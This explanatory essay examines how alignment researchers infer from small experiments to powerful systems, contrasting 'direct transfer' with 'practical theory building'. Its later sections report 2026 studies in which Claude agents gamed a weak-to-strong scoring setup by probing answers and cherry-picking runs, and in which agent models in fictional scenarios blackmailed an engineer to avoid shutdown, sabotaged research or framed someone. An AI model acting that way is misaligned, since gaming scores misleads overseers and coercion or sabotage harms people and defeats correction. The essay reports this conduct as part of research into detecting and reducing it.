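# Practical theory building and direct transfer in AI alignment research

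## The question and its terms

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Its researchers develop alignment techniques, which are methods of training, checking or designing a system for this purpose. They usually test these techniques where failure does little harm, such as on image classifiers, programs that play simple video games, and small language models. Many of them hope to eventually use the same techniques on a powerful system, meaning an AI that could cause catastrophic harm if it does not act as intended. Direct transfer and practical theory building are two ways of using these experiments to draw conclusions about powerful systems.

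In direct transfer, researchers infer that a technique will work on a powerful system because it worked on a weaker system or a narrower task. In practical theory building, they use small experiments to develop a theory, then justify deployment by the theory instead of by the experiments' success. The phrase "practical theory building" is Stuart Armstrong's, from a September 2022 podcast interview. Armstrong did not name the inference he was rejecting, and "direct transfer" is a label used here for convenience.

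### Evidence from somewhere else

Researchers who want to make an AI system more capable can train it, score it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), change the training and try again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, contrast this quick loop with alignment research. Alignment researchers would like to measure whether a system, once in use, takes harmful actions that nobody intended. They cannot safely measure this for a sufficiently advanced system, because they would have to put it where it could cause serious harm and then watch. Often, the system does not even exist yet.

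So they work with proxies. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, list tests of honesty, "model organisms" (models in which researchers deliberately produce a bad behaviour to study it), probes of a network's internal workings, and trials of techniques on weaker, safer models. Someone must then judge how much the result from each proxy reveals about the system of interest. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a "fuzzy" task, meaning one without clear criteria for a good answer, and expect people to make systematic errors in it. Writing the code for the experiment is a "crisp" task, because experts can agree on whether the code is right.

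Alignment plans that rest on theory also have to extrapolate. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* points out that every observation available today comes from a world without superintelligent AI, that is, AI well beyond human ability. A theorist who reasons about superintelligence on paper relies on a picture of the world learnt from those same observations. A defender of practical theory building therefore has to explain why a theory should extrapolate better than a technique used without one.

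### Training, and what can change after it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, the network produces an output for an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the process repeats over many examples. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to a category, typically learns this way from pictures that people have labelled.

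General-purpose systems such as chatbots are trained in several stages, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The first is pre-training, in which the network learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, either to adapt the model to a task such as reading radiological images or to make it more useful in general. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people evaluate the model's outputs, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Developers widely use this technique to steer language models, but researchers disagree about whether its success is, in the words of *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, "a positive sign or a dangerous distraction" for later systems.

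Such disagreement is possible because developers shape a network's behaviour through examples rather than written rules. They can test the network on new examples of the same kind and still not know what it will do with other kinds. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. For example, a classifier that learnt road signs from daylight photographs undergoes a distribution shift when someone uses it while driving through snow at night, and the snowy images are "out-of-distribution" for it. Moving a technique from a classifier to a powerful system is a bigger change, because both the situations and the system differ.

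Before deployment (releasing a system into real use), a developer may write a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. Any safety case for a powerful system needs an inference from what researchers have observed to what they could not safely observe. Direct transfer and practical theory building are possible ways to make that inference.

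### The exchange between Filan and Armstrong

Armstrong was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he moved to the company Aligned AI. His group there studied concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a concept or goal from a narrow setting to one where its original definition breaks down, and started with image classifiers. Daniel Filan interviewed him about this work in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the eighteenth episode of AXRP, a podcast on alignment research. Towards the end, Filan asked him which misunderstandings he would like to clear up.

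One of them, Armstrong replied, was the belief that his group expected to build up from solving image classification to solving alignment. "In a sense, it is the opposite," he said. The group already planned to align AI using the advanced form of concept extrapolation, and had looked for the simplest non-trivial problem to which it could apply the idea. Image classification served as a toy model, a deliberately simplified system for studying one mechanism. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that the theory seemed far enough along that the group needed practical results to feed back into it. He also said that images were the easiest place to start and had some commercial potential.

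Filan then described the worry as someone with the misunderstanding might. The group tries its method on a very simple example, learns some things and makes some tweaks, but aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) might require tweaks and lessons that the image case didn't.

Armstrong accepted that the way his group worked on images was not the way to align a dangerous superintelligence. The group could tweak and play around with a classifier, he said, precisely because a classifier is not an AGI. He described the work as, "in a sense, practical theory building". If the group ever had something to deploy on a very powerful AGI, it would be because work on images and other things had led to a theoretical framework that the group thought "sufficiently solid", not because "it works with images so it'll probably work with this AGI".

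Filan summarised this as a sequence: start with a proto-theory, play with image classifiers, develop a theory, check that it is solid and covers what it has to cover, and then use it on an AGI. Armstrong agreed and defended toy examples, which he said had been very useful in philosophy and physics. He said that relativity came from ideas like imagining oneself on a cannonball falling through the earth, and that many examples and counterexamples in alignment are also toy examples.

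The cannonball example does not fully support Armstrong's argument. Thought experiments helped to produce general relativity, but physicists had other reasons to trust it, including its explanation of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory of gravity had failed to explain. Alignment researchers have no comparable evidence to test a theory against before a powerful system exists. Armstrong also did not say in this exchange what would make a framework solid enough. Filan's objection applies to some extent to theories too, because a theory developed from the image case may lack whatever that case lacks.

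### One experiment, two inferences

An invented technique makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a group trains a classifier to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and it gets 40 out of 1,000 test photographs wrong. To reduce the errors, the group trains a panel of five such classifiers on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point. The system answers only when all five agree, and otherwise a person decides. Each classifier still gets 40 photographs wrong, but all five are wrong on only 2 of the same photographs, so the system gives 2 wrong answers instead of 40.

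Using direct transfer, the group would reason that a panel of five powerful systems that acts only when unanimous will avoid most of the harmful actions that a single system would take, for example in running an electricity grid. The evidence would be the score on mushrooms, and similar scores on birds or X-ray images would strengthen it.

A group using practical theory building would ask why the panel works. If the five classifiers erred independently, each with probability 0.04, all five would err together with probability 0.04⁵, about one in ten million. If they always erred on the same photographs, the probability would be 0.04 and the panel would be useless. The observed figure, 0.002, lies between the two, so the classifiers share some of their mistakes. The group changes the training photographs to find out which. It discovers that all five err together when the photographs favour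 an easy but false rule, such as "red caps are poisonous", which every classifier learns whatever its random start. The group's theory is then that a panel protects against errors caused by the random start but not against those caused by shared data.

With this theory, the group knows to check whether the five powerful systems learnt from the same data before it puts a panel in charge of the grid. If they did, the group has a reason to distrust the panel, even though it caught 38 of the 40 errors. A theory builder might also have learnt just as much if the panel had done badly on mushrooms, whereas someone relying on direct transfer would have dropped it.

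Filan's objection still applies. Five powerful systems might communicate and settle on an answer together, which mushroom classifiers cannot do, and the group's theory does not account for that. The theory builder's best reply is that a theory, unlike a bare success rate, comes with stated assumptions (here, that the five systems reach their answers separately), so a careful reader can see where it stops holding. A solid framework, in Armstrong's sense, would be a theory with good enough grounds, apart from the technique's own success, for people to rely on it in untested cases.

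### Pure theory, and tests of the system itself

Practical theory building is different from developing a theory of alignment without experiments, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall arguing in 2015 that alignment research did not have to wait for AIs to study, because there was already plenty of research to do. They also stress how much people could learn by studying the models that now exist.

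*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022), an essay published shortly before Armstrong's interview, argues against doing alignment research without experiments. The number of possible next moves at each stage of an argument is vast and grows exponentially with the argument's length. The premises are also uncertain, and without data nothing corrects a mistaken line of reasoning. If each of twenty independent steps has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has only about a 36 per cent chance. The essay treats relativity as a rare exception in the history of science, which makes relativity an awkward precedent for Armstrong to cite. Its proposal is still close to his. It recommends that researchers deliberately produce deception and similar failures in models too weak to be dangerous, measure them, and derive a more general theory from what they find.

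Testing the system that a developer means to deploy is a separate case, because it requires no inference from another system. The steam engine, which *Alignment needs empirical evidence* cites as a case of practice preceding theory, is an example. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712 and James Watt improved on it from 1764, decades before Sadi Carnot began to explain the limits of steam engines. Newcomen and Watt could run the engines they meant to use and scrap any that worked badly. AI developers likewise alternate between fine-tuning a model and testing it until it meets their specifications. With a powerful system, they can do this only in situations that are safe to stage, and Yudkowsky and Soares, in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, fear that the first real failure would be fatal.

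Direct transfer and practical theory building are the ends of a range, and most researchers combine them. Even someone who argues from a small success usually has a rough idea of why the large case should resemble it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that applying any lesson from weaker AIs to AIs that could defeat humanity relies on an untested theory of how minds change between the two. In their view, direct transfer also relies on a theory, though an unwritten one.

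Researchers combine the two approaches in different ways. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* calls for a general theory, but says in a footnote that practical methods, refined on less capable models, might solve the problem before anyone can explain why they work. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is most hopeful about work that people can check by experiment, formal methods or both, and wants to use it to help with the more conceptual work. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* recommends theories that predict what a model will do when it gains a given capability, tested on past models. It also recommends making each new model only slightly more powerful than the last, so that any theory has less extrapolating to do. Armstrong himself left a good deal to experiment. He told Filan that how easily one can extend human values to extreme new environments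 was "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

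## Direct transfer: what the inference assumes

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that direct transfer relies on an unwritten theory. Its outline takes only three lines to write down:

1. The technique worked in setting A.
2. Setting B resembles A in the respects on which the technique's success depends.
3. So the technique will work in setting B.

A "setting" here means both the system and the situations in which it is used. Suppose a developer trains a small chatbot to stop inventing answers by rewarding it for saying "I don't know" to general-knowledge questions it would otherwise get wrong. In tests, it then invents far fewer answers. The developer now wants the same behaviour from a much larger model that will advise doctors.

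Even the first premise takes some work to establish. The chatbot may have learnt to recognise gaps in its knowledge, or it may have learnt to say "I don't know" whenever a question is phrased like the difficult ones in training. If the test questions share that phrasing, a chatbot that learnt either one will get the same score.

The inference depends mostly on the second premise. The two settings need to be alike only in the respects that matter. For example, the size of the model may make no difference, while people's ability to tell which answers are wrong may matter a great deal because the reward depends on it. To know which respects matter, the developer needs some idea of how the technique works. Without one, the developer can only go by general resemblance, such as a similar network trained on similar text.

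Engineers who assess safety-critical software faced this problem long before alignment researchers did. People tend to trust a new program more if the same team has built similar ones successfully. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this assumes the new program belongs to the same population as the earlier ones. The inference can fail because the sample of past programs is small or because the new program does not belong to that population. They ask how similar building software that lands an aircraft automatically is to building software that carries a pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They knew of no way to measure this.

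### Larger models, new tasks and trends

The chatbot's developer could move to a larger model and keep the questions, the reward and everything else the same. This is the easiest step to check, because the developer can run the old tests on the new model for as long as testing is safe and people can still judge its answers. The main danger is that the larger model earns the reward in ways the smaller one could not, for example by inventing answers so plausible that people mark them as correct.

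The developer could instead keep the model and change the task from general knowledge to medical advice. The old tests would then be of little use, because a model that has learnt to express uncertainty when it lacks the answer to a question about capital cities may not do so when it lacks the answer to one about drug interactions. Mistakes in medical advice are also much more harmful.

A more careful developer would train models of several sizes, plot how often each invents an answer, and extend the curve to the size of the model that doctors will use. A curve is better evidence than a single success because it shows how the result changes with size. The developer still has to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the last measurement.

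Some curves of this kind have held up well, according to the evidence reviewed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and network size, and one study found this pattern over six orders of magnitude. Scores on actual tasks are less regular. One analysis predicted scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power, but performance on any single task is often unpredictable.

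All of these curves describe what models can do. A curve for an alignment technique needs its own measurements, and they have to measure the same thing at every model size. If larger models' invented answers are more convincing and people catch fewer of them, the measured rate of invented answers can fall while the true rate rises.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

For one simple case, mathematicians have made the second premise precise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users (the source) and then has to work for a new user (the target). They proved that

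target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

A classifier's error is the probability that it gives the wrong label, so the source error is how often the filter mislabels the kind of mail it was trained on.

The term λ (lambda) measures how well a single filter could serve both settings. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error among all the classifiers the training method could produce. It is large if the users disagree about what spam is, for instance because the new user wants newsletters that the others call junk. In that case, we can't expect to find a good filter for the new user by training only on the others' mail.

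The divergence compares how often two classifiers disagree on source mail with how often they disagree on target mail. It is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair of classifiers that the method could produce. A difference between the two kinds of mail adds nothing to the divergence if it affects none of these classifiers. For example, it does no harm if the new user's messages are longer, as long as no classifier in the class responds to length.

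The proof compares the trained filter, h, with the best joint filter, h*. On target mail, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source mail plus half the divergence. On source mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

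Suppose the filter misjudges 1 per cent of source mail. The best joint filter misjudges 0.5 per cent of source mail and 1.5 per cent of target mail, so λ is 2 per cent. Some pair of classifiers disagrees on 5 per cent of source mail and 35 per cent of target mail, and no pair has a wider gap, so half the divergence is 30 per cent. The bound is then 1 + 30 + 2, so the filter will misjudge at most 33 per cent of the new user's mail. That is a poor guarantee, since tossing a coin would misjudge 50 per cent, and a gap of 47 points instead of 30 would make the bound no better than the coin.

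The filter may still do very well on the new mail. Since λ is the smallest possible sum of the two errors, this filter's errors must add up to at least 2 per cent, and its target error lies between 1 and 33 per cent. The range is wide because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which the shift increases disagreement most between this filter and the one that achieves λ. Someone who relies on direct transfer can fairly reply that real shifts are seldom that bad, but this is a further claim about the shift, which a low source error does not support.

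Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate divergence from unlabelled examples. Roughly, a researcher mixes source and target messages and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimated divergence. Estimating from a sample adds a term to the bound. This term shrinks as the sample grows and increases with the flexibility of the class of classifiers, usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, at 95 per cent confidence, the term is about 57 percentage points with 10,000 messages from each setting and still about 7 with a million from each. It would be larger for large neural networks, which are far more flexible.

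For a powerful system, a developer usually cannot get even the unlabelled examples, because nobody has yet seen the situations the system will face. Measuring λ is harder still, since it requires correct labels from the target setting. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some classifier does well in both settings. Their theorem also applies only to one fixed classifier moved from source to target, so it does not cover a technique that produces a different network when applied to a new model. The theorem is useful for alignment as a guide to what a transfer argument needs, namely reasons to think that the relevant differences are small and that one solution could suit both settings.

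### What testing can show

When the acceptable failure rate is tiny, it is hard to show that a system meets it, even in the setting where the tests take place. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. After 300 clean trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. At that failure rate, a system that took ten million actions a day would still fail about ten times a day.

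Civil aviation has worked with stricter requirements for decades. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common rule for passenger aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini also show that after watching a program run for some number of hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for as long again. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before expecting even odds of a billion more.

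Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated test times for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes does not help much. In one program they examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.08 per cent after the sixth, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line stayed straight, the program would reach the required level once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

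Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their argument after some twenty years and noted that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Doubts had shifted to questions such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the "test oracle", which decides if each output is right, can be trusted. AI developers are in much the same position. They can run many copies of a chatbot at once, so three million short conversations may be feasible. But three million rewordings of the same thousand questions are not three million independent trials. Someone or something also has to decide whether each reply was harmful, which is often a fuzzy judgement in the sense that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

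The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could use a program's measured reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. For a powerful system, this is a more serious limit than the number of trials, because a developer can run trials only in situations that are safe to stage.

If testing supports only modest claims, stronger confidence has to come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer needs nearly all of that confidence before the test begins, and needs scientific grounds for it. Engineers in other fields often have such grounds. They use theories that predict how a design will behave, and they add a safety margin, such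 as building a bridge to carry several times its expected load. The margin works because the strain on a bridge rises steadily with the load. Software generally lacks this continuity and fails when a specific, unforeseen combination of events occurs. For a chatbot, it is unclear what would count as a heavier load.

Systems without such grounds may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches in the United States that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learnt how reliable such products were by running very many copies of them. Regulators also approve systems on weaker evidence than their own numerical targets seem to require. *Design for validation* reports that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, and quotes the authority's head of avionics as admitting that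 it could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Strigini would rather officials openly treat such a decision as a choice about acceptable risk than stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

### The case for relying on experiment

Machine learning has long progressed by trial and error. Shah and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computing power beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Such methods eventually overtook those tailored to the problem in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Developers of the largest language models now use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to measurements, to help choose how much data and computing power to use. Developers who waited for a theory before building anything would have missed most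 of this progress. The record is less encouraging for alignment researchers, because they lack the quick loop of training and scoring that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Some alignment techniques also have a track record. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, has stayed in use through several generations of language models. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much to trust a method with such a record. If the method has succeeded in all n uses, and an observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 6/7 after five generations and 11/12 after ten. The formula treats each use as an independent trial with the same chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was probably too optimistic for ordinary software, and it is hard to defend for models that become more capable each time. A one-in-seven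 chance of failure may be tolerable for a new chatbot, but it is far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued for experiments on the most capable models available. Her example was the language model GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. It could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it tended to write like them. She challenged researchers to get the best advice out of such a model when it has more information about the subject than the people training it.

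One way to study this is an arrangement she called "sandwiching". Experts, such as professional programmers, first train a model to do a task well. People who cannot program then try to train it to the same standard, perhaps by splitting the problem into parts or having other models explain the code. Comparing their result with the experts' shows how close they came. The non-programmers stand in for humanity facing a system that nobody fully understands, although in that case there will be no experts to provide the answer.

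Cotra's general reason was that people should practise on something as close as possible to the real thing. She thought toy demonstrations would teach researchers less about practical matters, such as how to select and train the people who judge a model's answers, and that some solutions might depend on details of how large models behave. With this strategy, researchers would also be more likely to first meet serious failures in models too weak to do catastrophic harm. In terms of the second premise, the strategy makes settings A and B more alike, so the inference requires less extrapolation.

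In a 2022 online discussion, Cotra wrote that she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to be empirical, and that she was quite sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center, which her husband had founded, and she declared this conflict of interest. She also found much of the existing empirical work less exciting than it could be, partly because it did not address what she saw as the core difficulties. Another participant replied that the empirical work of the previous five years had mostly made AI systems more capable and had made almost no progress on alignment.

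Cotra prefers experiments, but this does not mean she is confident in direct transfer. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she argues that the simplest way to build a transformative AI would be to train a powerful model with human feedback on a wide variety of difficult tasks. She thinks this would probably end in an AI takeover unless developers add specific countermeasures, and she wants experiments partly to find them.

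### Approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. They call this the approximate continuity assumption. If it holds, they can test their methods repeatedly as models improve and discover any mistaken assumption that only shows up at a higher level of capability. Their methods need to work for the next several increases in scale, and they can address much more powerful systems later. They also favor this approach because they think that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time.

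The spam-filter bound roughly illustrates the advantage, although it does not strictly apply to a series of different models. Suppose a shift that adds 30 points to the bound is split into ten steps of 3 points each. A developer who tests once and then makes the whole shift has to allow for all 30 points, while one who measures the error again after every step has to allow for only 3 at a time. The gain comes entirely from the new measurements, because ten untested steps of 3 points still add up to 30.

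Under this assumption, Shah and colleagues can accept a sudden improvement if it does not take a model from complete inability to reliable performance in one step, if such improvements are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if each is confined to a narrow ability. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at one part of a cyberattack would probably still be limited by the other parts.

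They defend the assumption partly from the history of technology. When thousands of people work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. A search for exceptions found several cases in which a measure of a technology advanced by more than a century's worth of progress at once, but the researchers who ran the search still considered a jump in AI fairly unlikely.

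The record of language models up to April 2025 also supports this. Scores averaged over many tasks tend to rise smoothly. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90 per cent, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had selected because earlier models did badly on it. Both jumps followed an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more, a larger step than developers usually take.

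Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score models. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to score. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its score rises from about 3 to 59 per cent. The improvement is much more gradual when measured digit by digit. Shah and colleagues admit that this does not fully justify their assumption. People often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program with one wrong line may not run, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has happened.

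Shah and colleagues acknowledge other weak points. Someone outside the company might discover a new way of using a model that is already on sale, giving every user abilities that nobody has tested for safety. A completely new approach to building AI would force them to rethink their plans. The assumption also does not limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, progress could be smooth relative to the effort invested and still leave people only weeks to respond to each new problem. In that case, they expect to need AI systems to help with the safety work too.

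Approximate continuity is also not enough for direct transfer, because it concerns how much models can do, whereas an alignment technique has to keep working on what they choose to do. A model might gradually get better at finding flaws in the tests it is given and begin to exploit them only once it can do so reliably. Developers can correct errors along the way only if they see them in time, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* warns that the misaligned behaviour they have dealt with so far is the easy version.

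## What happened when alignment techniques were moved to new settings

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published experiments in which they developed an alignment technique in one setting and measured its effects in another. The new setting had a different task, a different model, or both. Several techniques kept working, but one that had done well on small models had no measurable effect on a commercial model.

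### Weak teachers and strong students

If AI systems become able to answer questions that their human supervisors can't, the supervisors will sometimes reward wrong answers. Weak-to-strong supervision reproduces this problem on a small scale. A small language model, the teacher, labels examples, some of them wrongly, and researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels. They hope the student will outperform the teacher by using what it learnt in pre-training.

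They measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of test questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. If the student gets 70 per cent after training on the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 would mean that the teacher's mistakes had not lowered the student's score.

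In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model. The teacher and student were openly available Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights, that had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

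That figure is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever version best suited the test questions. One agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest and built the next generation on it. Agents also worked out some correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but choosing the best of many submissions inflates the score even without cheating.

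Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' ideas on the new tasks of judging whether mathematics solutions and pieces of code were correct. They let themselves retune numerical settings but not alter the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its April announcement of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the judgements the student made before fine-tuning, which were much poorer on code.

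The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and its data on which replies are more helpful, so the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method was tried on Sonnet 4. Anthropic described it as the agents' "most effective method", and the technology news site The Decoder repeated the claim in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, under a headline about results that "vanished in production". Wen and colleagues, who ran the trial, describe it only as one of the top-performing ideas. They identify it as "EM posterior", which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, while another idea scored 0.93 and the best scored 0.97. Their account is preferable because it is more specific, and it means that the trial did not test the method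 that scored 0.97.

### Why the method stopped working

EM posterior is meant to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. Before any fine-tuning, it prompts the strong model to pick the better of two replies, using several wordings of the question and showing the replies in both orders. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It then combines the strong model's judgments with the teacher's labels by Bayes' rule, trains the student on the resulting probabilities, and repeats the calculation with the student's predictions.

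Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever reply is better. If the strong model gives A only a 20 per cent chance of being better, the combined probability is

0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

so the method now favours B. If the strong model has no preference and gives A a 50 per cent chance, the combined probability is 0.70 and the teacher's label stands. The method can therefore correct mistakes only where the strong model already has a fairly clear opinion.

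On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they measured those preferences. They had the model answer with a single letter and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to whole replies. If they are right, the method may still work on Sonnet 4 with a better measure of its preferences.

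Under this explanation, the second premise of direct transfer is that researchers can extract useful judgements from the strong model in the new setting before fine-tuning it. This is much more precise than "the new model resembles the old one", and the earlier failure on code suggested the same condition. A researcher could check it with little compute by measuring the strong model's preferences on a sample of the new data before training anything.

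### Safety training for chatbots that began to act

Anthropic had also, in effect, tested transfer without planning to when it trained the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations with users, but people also use such models as agents, which take actions through tools such as email. In fictional test scenarios, agents built on several companies' models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

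In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether training for other abilities might have encouraged it. They concluded that the main cause was that the safety training, which was based on conversations, did not cover tool use. It had been sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat. In situations the training does not cover, a model tends to fall back on what it learnt in pre-training, which includes a good deal of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which would be expected if the safety training had become attached to the Claude character.

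The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like those in the tests. They had Claude generate situations that offered an AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined. These came to roughly 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The training reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

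The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model still declined in every transcript, but it tended to discuss its ethical reasons. The best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent. Both kinds of transcript showed good conduct, so the improvement must have come from something else in the responses. The most obvious candidate is the added reasoning.

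Another training set looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security specialist at an electricity grid asks whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. Training on three million tokens of such conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like data had. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

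The quality of the advice mattered a lot. To produce the data, Claude drafted a reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, almost as often as with no extra training.

### Suppressing a behaviour and changing a disposition

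A developer can reduce a bad behaviour in a test without changing the tendency that produced it. Suppose a model gives in to 20 per cent of temptations to blackmail and 20 per cent of other temptations. One kind of training lowers only the blackmail rate, to 0 per cent. Another lowers both rates to 2 per cent. A developer who tests only for blackmail will choose the first model, although the second is much safer in general. The blackmail results will also no longer indicate the first model's other faults.

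Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of this problem when training on test-like scenarios lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on audits that the training had not targeted. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then blackmailed people in almost none of the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on copies of Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

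It is harder to establish whether the advice conversations changed a disposition, since researchers infer dispositions from behaviour in varied situations and cannot test every situation. The advice data was also not entirely independent of the test, because Claude wrote the prompts after reading a summary of the worrying behaviour. Even Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers about values when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character they were trying to teach.

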